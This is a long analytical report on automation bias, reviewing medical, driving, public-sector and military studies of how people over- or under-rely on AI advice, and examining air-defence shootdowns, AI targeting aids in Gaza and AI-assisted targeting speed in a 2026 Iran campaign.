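The best readers score nine points higher than the worst when the test contains many errors, but only about three points higher when it contains few, even though they are still more than twice as likely to reject a bad suggestion. A trial that uses a targeting system's ordinary output, without planted errors, could therefore make careful and careless reviewers look almost the same.

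The experiment cannot show how much harm wrong ratings do in a real clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not measured how the same radiologists read without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been harder to read.

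A smaller study did make that comparison, for omission errors. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71 percent when working alone but only 39 percent with the AI switched on. The software had left these cancers unmarked, much as a targeting screen might show no warning about a clinic. The researchers chose the images to include many AI errors, so this result is also weak evidence of how often such misses happen in practice.

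### Fluent advice from a language model

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that a team in Pakistan ran between June and August 2025. The trial tested advice given as written explanations, rather than as a single number like a mammogram rating. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to question their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

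Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 percent for the quality of their reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 8 to 20. The group given flawed recommendations also ranked the right diagnosis first in 76 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent for the other group. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70 percent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

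If the errors had no effect on the three clean cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Some of that loss may have come from missing good recommendations rather than from seeing wrong ones. Doctors given no recommendations might have done equally badly on the same cases, but the trial had no group without ChatGPT to test this. It also could not test whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every participant had taken it, though the training did not remove the problem.

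*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model than ChatGPT-4o, again with errors planted in three of six cases. A warning display raised scores by 7.6 points. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it does not make its users better at spotting the ones that remain.

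Doctors can also benefit too little from good advice. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 percent and those without scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. Only the last is plainly algorithm aversion, but all three limit the benefit of a good tool. The two trials therefore do not contradict each other. Doctors who cannot reliably tell good advice from bad can accept bad advice in one case and fail to use good advice in the next.

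### Large screening trials

Trials in real clinics have produced more favorable results for automation. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which would rise if readers overlooked more cancers, was no worse (1.55 per 1,000 with AI against 1.76 without). In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that highlighted suspicious growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40 to 55 percent.

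These results are strong evidence against using Dratsch's study of 27 radiologists to argue that people should not work with AI advice. The Swedish radiologists were presumably open to the same bias, but they still did better with the software because it was right often enough that its help outweighed any errors it caused.

Sánchez suggests a further reason. The screening software marks a spot, which the doctor can easily check by looking there. A language model's diagnosis is harder to check, because checking it takes much of the reasoning needed to make one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a yellow box around a vehicle is more like the screening software's mark, while a ranked list of targets is more like the language model's diagnosis.

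The evidence of benefit is also of higher quality. It comes from large randomised trials, while the evidence of harm comes mostly from small or artificial experiments. This is partly because researchers usually design large trials to detect benefits and recruit too few people to detect rare harms. A trial that finds no such harm is therefore only weak evidence of safety.

### Skill after months of AI assistance

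Automation bias concerns how people act while they have the software's advice, but a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues measured how doctors perform once the software is off. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced detection software and the rest in the three months after. The share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

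That is a large drop, equal to one patient in 17, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. But they did not assign the procedures at random, so the centres may have used the software on different kinds of patient, or something else may have changed between the two periods. Sánchez found no other study that measured the effect directly. The study is an early warning that doctors may lose skill within months, but it cannot show whether the loss lasts, or whether the doctors kept their skill but looked less carefully.

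Planting errors while the software is running may reveal that analysts in a targeting cell have stopped looking hard. But if they have lost the ability to recognise a launcher, this may become clear only when jamming takes the system down and they have to work without it.

### Drivers and Tesla's Autopilot

The evidence from driving comes from accidents. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed on some roads, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. A few weeks earlier, Tesla's president had tested Autopilot and written in an email that he kept missing motorway exits because he was absorbed in calls and messages.

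In their brief on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues summarise a review of nearly 1,000 crashes by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. Drivers had apparently misused Tesla's Autopilot in foreseeable ways in at least 13 fatal crashes and many more that caused serious injuries. The regulator also found that Autopilot's design did too little to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend the Autosteer feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers did not have to take training, and they could ignore some of the new safety features. In April 2024 the regulator opened an investigation into the update itself.

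These findings don't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous. A fair comparison would need crash rates, not just counts, which means knowing how far people drove with and without the system on similar roads. Investigators also judge a driver's inattention after the fact, when they know there was something to see.

The driving cases show that people neglect to supervise automation even when their own lives depend on it. An analyst who confirms a target usually faces less personal danger than a driver on a motorway, so fear of being hurt cannot keep her alert. The regulator's word "foreseeable" also matters, because if designers can predict that the person in charge will stop watching, an instruction to keep watching does not discharge their responsibility.

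### Officials and algorithmic advice

The most substantial contrary evidence comes from public administration. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow an algorithm's prediction when other information warns against it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, while others received an equivalent one from a human expert. If people are especially prone to follow automated advice, they should follow the algorithm more than the expert.

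The researchers found no automation bias in two experiments, one with 605 participants and one with 904, or when they repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. The three studies included more than 2,800 people, compared with 80 students in the flight simulation and 27 radiologists in the mammogram study.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did find selective adherence in the experiment with 904 people. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when it matched a stereotype about the group to which the person being assessed belonged. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of a risk-scoring algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert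 to discrimination. This is plausible, but the study had no civil servants from before the scandal to compare them with.

The decisions in these experiments were hypothetical, but most of the evidence for automation bias also comes from simulations, so that is not a reason to dismiss the results. They do, however, address a narrower question than the flight experiments. Suppose people follow wrong advice 60 percent of the time, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's test would find no automation bias, but a targeting cell would still approve most of its bad nominations.

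Other evidence is mixed on whether advice from a machine influences people more than advice from a human. In the game described by Jovchevski and colleagues, advice from an AI changed people's choices, but advice from a human expert did not. However, Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. The Dutch experiments also showed participants the warning signals, so they could not detect whether people fail to look for contrary evidence.

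The strongest conclusion from the Dutch work is that researchers should not assume people generally defer more to software than to other people. If they don't, replacing a targeting aid with human staff will not by itself make commanders more sceptical.

Selective adherence would be a separate danger. Suppose a system wrongly nominates 50 people in a district that analysts regard as hostile and 50 in a district they regard as friendly. If the analysts catch 40 percent of the errors in the first district and 80 percent in the second, they approve 30 wrong targets among people they already suspected and ten in the friendly district. Their average of 60 percent looks respectable because it leaves out this difference.

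Over-reliance on automation can also do great damage when nobody is under time pressure. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, who run its local branches, because a faulty accounting system showed money missing from their tills. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as automation bias, since those in charge preferred to believe in hundreds of thefts rather than a software fault. They also quote a researcher who calls it a "gross failure of management". Both explanations may be right, because an institution that has bought a system and defended it in court has reasons to trust it that have little to do with psychology.

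### What carries over to targeting

Expertise protects people less than armed forces might hope. Airline pilots shut down healthy engines, and radiologists with long experience accepted wrong ratings about half the time. Experience did help the radiologists, but they had probably spent years reading mammograms without software. A young analyst who learned to find launchers on Maven lacks that experience, so she may be closer to the inexperienced mammogram readers, who gave the right rating only one time in five when the suggestion was wrong. Judging by the doctors in Pakistan, general instruction in how AI works is unlikely to make up the difference.

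The doctors in that trial also had more time, an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case. That is about ten times the 72 seconds that the pace the Army hopes for would leave each member of a 20-person cell. The doctors' error rate cannot safely be scaled up to match the shorter time, because time pressure does not always make people accept more wrong advice. But the trial's result depended on people having time to think, so it should not reassure an armed force.

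The number of errors is harder to extrapolate to military use. Researchers made the aid fail on 12 percent of events in the flight simulation, 30 percent of suggestions in the mammogram test and half the cases in the language-model trial. If a targeting system errs less often, the experiments exaggerate the total damage. They may also understate the chance that an operator misses any particular error, since people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

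Civilian work usually offers better feedback than military work. A laboratory can examine the growth that an endoscopist removes, and a driver learns within seconds that Autopilot has missed a trailer. Even with better feedback, errors can go unnoticed. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could see the pattern. Those hospitals knew what eventually happened to their patients, whereas a targeting cell often cannot find out who was in a building that was struck.

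None of the civilian studies included an opponent trying to deceive the software. An enemy who learns what a detector looks for can hide launchers from it and build decoys that it will label as launchers with high confidence. The error rate from last month's trial is then a poor guide to how much analysts should rely on the detector this month, because the enemy has chosen where it will fail next. The enemy can also build decoys that fool people, such as a dummy launcher that looks real in every image the analyst can call up, so even an analyst who checks everything may approve the strike.

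## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and civilians on military tasks

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on military tasks than on flying or medicine. In the main ones, people had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones or decide whether to approve a strike. Cadets at the US Military Academy rarely changed their answers to match wrong advice from an AI system. Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from software. Both results count against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a targeting aid proposes. But the experiments could detect only some of the ways people rely too much on software.

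### Friend or foe in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, China, Russia and six other countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

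In each round, participants gave a first answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers varied at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

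Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with knowledge of it. People who know nothing about AI would distrust it, while those who know a little would overestimate their understanding and trust it too much, a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect. People who know a lot would trust it about as much as it deserves. They scored each participant's background in AI from quiz questions, exposure to the subject and practical experience. The predicted chance that a participant would change an answer after AI advice was 20 percent at the lowest score, peaked at 25 percent and fell to 16 percent at the highest.

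The result fits the theory, but it shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so, and someone who switches often may be correcting mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn give some evidence on this for participants who had done badly during practice. When the advice changed these participants' answers, it corrected an error about half the time among those with little background in AI and nearly 70 percent of the time among those with the most. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose which advice to take, as well as how much.

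The upper end of the curve also depends on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions fully correctly. Since researchers cannot assign a background in AI at random, high scorers may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Most participants were poor at the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a source that has supposedly been tested extensively. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. An analyst who can no longer recognise a launcher would presumably behave more like the second group.

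The participants had no general preference for machines. People switched most often for a human analyst when the researchers described the source as well tested, but more often for the AI when they described it as still in testing.

### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey who had attended university. By both measures used, the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often. The measures cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

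| Measure | Cadets | Civilians | Rounds counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice only |
| Kept the first answer after right AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

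The top row understates how often people make the error when the advice is wrong, which is what matters to a targeting cell, because it includes rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could make the error. The second row is a better guide. It draws on 870 rounds across the two groups and is adjusted for age, sex, accuracy during practice, background in AI and attitudes to AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 4 to 12 percent for the cadets and 15 to 21 percent for the civilians, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

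Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and instruction in AI made the cadets better judges of when to trust it, though they say they cannot prove this. The cadets did know more about AI than the civilians, and they were more sceptical of it. Among civilians, the share who thought AI more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed. Among cadets, it was seven points smaller.

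However, neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for the other factors. This weakens the case that AI instruction was the cause. It also does not confirm the curve from the earlier survey, although the analysis tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

Skill at the task is another possible cause. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill, so this may have removed only part of its effect. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and more than half of those invited did not complete the survey. The civilians came from nine countries, and the adjusted comparison did not include nationality.

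The two surveys were also three years apart. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had much experience of chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter much, because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. That is a good reason to doubt that the date made the task easier for one group, but it doesn't settle whether people in 2022 trusted an "AI algorithm" as much as similar people would have in 2025. Any difference could have gone in either direction.

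The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that the source had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when told that it was still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a human made almost no difference. For the civilians, the description of testing hardly mattered (11.7 against 11.4 percent). The article's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high as these, so the pattern is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

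It is encouraging that future officers care whether a system has been tested, but the cadets were relying on a claim they could not check. The researchers had set accuracy and description separately, so the source described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. An armed force could expect the same increase in trust if it wrongly told its analysts that a system was thoroughly tested.

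### How often people rejected right advice

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The figures they give for the cadets are 44.4 percent and 3.9 percent, respectively. If those figures measured what they appear to, algorithm aversion would be a far bigger problem than automation bias, at least on this task.

The first figure is almost certainly too high. The article says that the analysis covered only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals don't fit. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, or 1,180 in all. About 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519, nearly the same as the 516 that the researchers counted. Counting only contradictions would have left far fewer. The "rejections" therefore appear to include rounds in which a cadet identified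 the aircraft correctly, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer.

A rough reconstruction shows how much this matters, assuming that half of the AI advice was right, as the design implies, and that participants' first answers were right as often as in practice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed share of first answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which right advice contradicted the first answer | 59 | 382 |
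| Of these, participant rejected the advice | 30 (51%) | 304 (80%) |
| Rounds in which wrong advice contradicted the first answer | 199 | 414 |
| Of these, participant followed the advice | 20 (10%) | 143 (35%) |

On these assumptions, people still rejected right advice more readily than they followed wrong advice. But the cadets did better than the civilians on both counts, whereas the published figures show no difference between them in aversion. The civilians' rate of following wrong advice also rises to about one in three, which is closer to the results in medicine and aviation.

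The reconstruction depends heavily on how accurate the cadets' first answers are assumed to be. If those answers were right 85 percent of the time, the cadets rejected only about a quarter of the right advice that contradicted them. At around 88 percent, the difference between aversion and automation bias disappears. The time limit could equally have made their first answers worse than in practice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cadets follow wrong advice less than civilians do, but poor evidence of how averse either group is.

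Rejecting the AI's advice was not always a mistake, either. The AI was right only half the time, so its advice was worthless on a question with two possible answers. A participant who knew this would have ignored the advice throughout, and the researchers would have counted about half of those decisions as aversion.

### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, uses a task much closer to deciding to kill someone than identifying an aircraft from its outline is. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI decision aid used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

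The participants judged intelligence that either an AI system or human analysts had provided about possible targets. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the plan for the project, allowed that personnel might defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because of the software's limits and doubts about who would be responsible for its errors.

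*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers rather than software, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical writers often assume, without evidence, that commanders will rubber-stamp AI recommendations, and that these writers overlook people's tendency to distrust machines when the stakes are high. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

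The study seriously challenges that assumption because it used a large military sample and a decision much like the one that worries critics. But it compares willingness to approve strikes nominated by AI with willingness to approve those based on human intelligence, and preferring human intelligence is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable. An officer who approves fewer AI-nominated strikes may have heard about errors in such systems. She may also approve too many strikes from both sources. The Dutch experiments with civil servants left the same question open.

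The officer's caution also depends on knowing how much harm a strike would do. In a real targeting cell, the estimate of civilian harm may come from the same software that proposed the target. If the database omits the clinic beside the launcher, the screen will show little collateral damage, and the officer will have less reason to hesitate over a strike that endangers patients.

Shereshevsky writes that giving participants more information about a target eliminated the gap between intelligence from humans and intelligence from AI. The abstract says, more cautiously, that "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

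If explanations lead officers to approve more AI-nominated strikes, that could be an improvement or a new danger, depending on which strikes they approve. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong, and officers without explanations approve 60 percent of both valid and wrong targets. They approve 540 valid targets and 60 wrong ones. With explanations, they approve 750 in total. If the explanations only made the software more persuasive, that total would include 675 valid targets and 75 wrong ones. If they helped officers spot errors, it might include 720 valid targets and 30 wrong ones. The approval rate would be 75 percent in both cases, so comparing approval rates would not distinguish them. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

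The design may also limit what the study shows about explanations. A reader who summarised the article in a comment on Schneier's blog says that the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each strike scenario. If the evidence for the effect of this data comes from comparing the two experiments, some other difference between them could have contributed. The same reader reports that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and conservatives. If so, the officer's view of the enemy would be a separate source of error, much as stereotypes about a group influenced some participants in the Dutch study.

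Aversion also does not guarantee fewer strikes. Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets that software can produce. He contrasts a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, they would approve 80 targets a year from the human-led process and 7,300 from the AI system. Reluctance to approve AI nominations may therefore reduce the share of errors that get through while the number that get through rises.

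### Why the military and civilian results differ

Low stakes are a weak explanation. The participants in all these military experiments knew that nobody would die, but the pilots who shut down a healthy engine also knew they were in a simulator. Being observed may matter more. Another reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the Israeli personnel were more cautious because researchers were studying them. That is possible, especially with a controversial targeting system, although pilots and doctors in experiments also know that researchers are watching.

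What people say about AI is even weaker evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how the armed forces should use and oversee it. These answers don't establish how the respondents would act, though their caution is reassuring. The airline pilots gave cautious answers on their questionnaire after most of them had done the opposite in the simulator.

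The order of events in the aircraft task better explains the low rates of over-reliance. Participants had to give an answer before they saw any advice, so they had already looked at the evidence. A busy analyst who confirms the software's yellow box may never look at the evidence properly. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw the suggested rating with the image, and Skitka's students could wait for the aid to prompt them. The aircraft task can therefore detect what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, but it can barely detect the weak form, in which people don't look at the evidence.

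People may also stick to an answer because they have just given it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first judgment.

Short exposure probably matters too. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, and half the advice they received was wrong. People in civilian studies stopped checking an aid once they were used to it being nearly always right, and the cadets had no chance to get used to such an aid. A cadet who would catch an error during a short survey might miss one after months of deployment.

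Fatigue and competing work are less certain explanations. Participants in the aircraft experiments did only one task, for a few minutes, which should have helped them. But people with a single task also over-relied on automation in some civilian studies. Long shifts may still wear analysts down, but the evidence does not justify attributing most of the gap to them.

The aircraft experiments also did not test for omission errors. When the researchers gave no recommendation, participants moved on to the next round after their first answer, so nobody had to notice a danger that the software had failed to mention, such as ambulances outside an unlisted clinic. A low rate of switching to wrong advice does not measure these errors, which Skitka's students made far more often with the aid than without it.

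Finally, the participants had no commander waiting for them to approve more targets, and they did not have to justify rejections in writing. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre on ethical choices in battle describes a worry that soldiers will take less care if they can blame a decision aid when things go wrong. Survey respondents have no need to shift blame. In a real unit, fear of blame could instead lead an officer to prefer approving a strike that a human colleague had vouched for. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with whole teams to study the influence of standing orders, which surveys of individuals cannot reproduce.

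These differences suggest that the military and civilian experiments partly measure different things. The cadet and Israeli results make it less likely that soldiers are in awe of AI, but they don't show whether a soldier who is sceptical of AI will still check the thousandth label as carefully as the first.

A modest change to the West Point experiment would help to find out. Half the cadets could see the AI's label with the picture, before giving any answer, and the AI could be wrong 2 percent of the time instead of half the time. Researchers would need 12,900 rounds, or about 55 for each of 236 cadets, to collect as many rounds with wrong advice as the original experiment had (about 258).

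## What happened in air defence, Gaza and Iran

Real operations have no planted errors or comparison group, so investigators must work out afterwards what the software showed and how its users interpreted it. A wrong strike is a case of over-reliance only if the software gave bad advice or failed to warn, and a user who had the time and evidence to notice the error went along with it. If the rules would have led any careful person to the same result, the procedure was at fault. Of the four best-known military cases, only the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit the term "automation bias" well.

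### The USS *Vincennes* in 1988

The *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing 290 people. According to the 2024 brief on automation bias by Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing after take-off. The crew reported a military aircraft descending, as an attacker might, and the ship fired.

The crew erred even though the system was right, so the case counts against the idea that crews simply follow the machine. It is less clear that the crew distrusted Aegis. The brief says that they "did not seem to recognize the information", whereas the later study of West Point cadets by Kahn and colleagues says that the crew rejected it. A sailor who misreads a screen under stress has not rejected its advice. The brief also does not make clear whether Aegis labelled the aircraft as civilian or only displayed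 data from which a calmer crew would have worked it out, in which case there was no recommendation to reject.

The crew had reason to expect an attack. Their ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence reports had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier. Later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The Navy had little evidence beforehand of how a crew would read the display in a confused fight, because threats in the Aegis trials Ding describes came from a predictable area at times the crews could guess.

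Kahn and colleagues treat the Navy as the service that taught its people to doubt the machine, and cite a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown. The manual warned that the equipment that sends identification requests to aircraft might be faulty. It also told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply did not come. Doubt about a machine can be dangerous too, because under that rule an airliner with a broken transponder becomes a target unless somebody finds other evidence in time.

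### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified and shot down coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. In a third friendly-fire incident, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system.

Patriot and Aegis offer their crews nearly the same choices, which Kahn and colleagues set side by side in their brief.

| What the software does | Name in Aegis | Name in Patriot | What it leaves to the crew |
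|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks aircraft and missiles | Manual identification | Manual identification | Identifying each track and deciding whether to fire |
| Also identifies tracks | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode | Deciding whether to fire |
| Also picks out threats to engage | Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Firing or holding fire |
| Also fires | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | Stopping an engagement in time |

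The bottom row was the Army's default for Patriot, whereas the Navy preferred to have sailors identify tracks themselves. The Army had a good reason, since an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. But the same batteries also tracked many friendly aircraft. Suppose 2,000 friendly flights pass for every enemy missile, and the software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a threat. It then gives two false alarms for every real missile, and a crew that fires at everything the software flags will hit more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles.

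The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found a chain of failures, "some human and some machine", and concluded that the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. It also reported that the Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster.

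In some of the incidents, however, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an engagement against a track that the system had wrongly identified, which is a clear commission error. Patriot's reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War, together with the Army's guidance and drills, had also inclined operators towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", in a phrase the brief quotes.

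Ding found that operators and pilots knew about most of Patriot's identification problems before the war, so the Army could have acted sooner. A trial with planted friendly aircraft would have shown how often crews confirmed the system's mistakes.

Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias requires contrary evidence within the operator's reach. If a crew's screen showed nothing that contradicted the label, confirming it was a mistake but not automation bias by this definition. The board faulted the displays, so some of the operators may have had little information to judge by. Even so, this is the best-supported case of over-reliance in military operations, and the Army's own rules and training helped to produce it.

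The record does not show whether the Navy's approach is safer than the Army's. Navy practice preceded one shootdown that killed 290 people, and Army practice preceded two that killed three people in total. These death tolls mostly reflect the size of the aircraft, and nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each service's crews handled correctly under similar pressure.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

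Israel has used two decision aids in Gaza: Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which picks out people who may be militants. Early press reports claimed that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on each person. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) also mentions reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions. The Israeli military rejected these accounts and said that its analysts check each target independently.

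Later reporting changed this account again. Kahn and colleagues doubt the claim that reviews took only seconds, and they emphasise the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Their source for both points is a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, cited in a footnote. This is not strong evidence, but the distinction between a hasty review and a permissive rule is important.

A system of this kind gives each person a score, and commanders decide how high a score must be before a person becomes a candidate for attack. Suppose that at a strict threshold the system proposes 10,000 people, of whom 5 percent are not militants, and at a looser threshold it proposes 30,000, of whom 15 percent are not. Its errors rise from 500 to 4,500. If analysts catch half of them, they approve 250 wrong targets at the strict threshold and 2,250 at the looser one. To approve only 250 at the looser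 threshold, they would have to catch 94 percent of the errors.

These figures are invented, but they show why the threshold can matter more than the analyst's vigilance. An analyst who approves a person because the score meets the official standard may simply be following orders. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told a congressional human rights commission in testimony reported by Military Times that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within limits that people have set.

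The two explanations can both be true. A commander might accept a low threshold and allow almost no time for review, and each choice would make the other more dangerous.

More time might not have helped the analysts. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites the organisation's research on four digital tools that Israel has used in Gaza, and says the tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. If an analyst knows a man only through the data that produced his score, she cannot discover that the data are wrong, even if she has an hour instead of 20 seconds.

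There are no public figures on how long the analysts spent on each case, how often they rejected Lavender's recommendations, or how often the people they approved were in fact militants. Without these, outsiders cannot judge whether the analysts over-relied on Lavender, or how far automation bias contributed. On present evidence, Gaza is mainly a case about rules and data.

### How fast the Iran campaign moved

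The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The language models involved included Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok. In a sworn declaration for a lawsuit against xAI, which Just Security quotes, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated that a government version of Grok had contributed to workflows in Maven and had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours.

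Dividing the time by the number of targets gives the following rates.

| Period | Targets | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 96 hours | 2,000 | 173 seconds |
| First month | 13,000 | About 200 seconds |

O'Connor gives the monthly total without separating American strikes from Israeli ones, so it may cover more forces than the 96-hour figure.

It is easy to read the first row as saying that somebody had 86 seconds to check each target. That would be true only if a single team had reviewed all 1,000 targets, one after another, during the day of the strikes. The average time for a review depends on how many teams there were and how long each of them worked:

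average review time = (number of teams × hours worked by each) / number of targets

If 20 teams had each worked ten hours a day for the ten days before the war, they would have had 2,000 hours, or two hours for each target, and the missiles would still have landed every 86 seconds.

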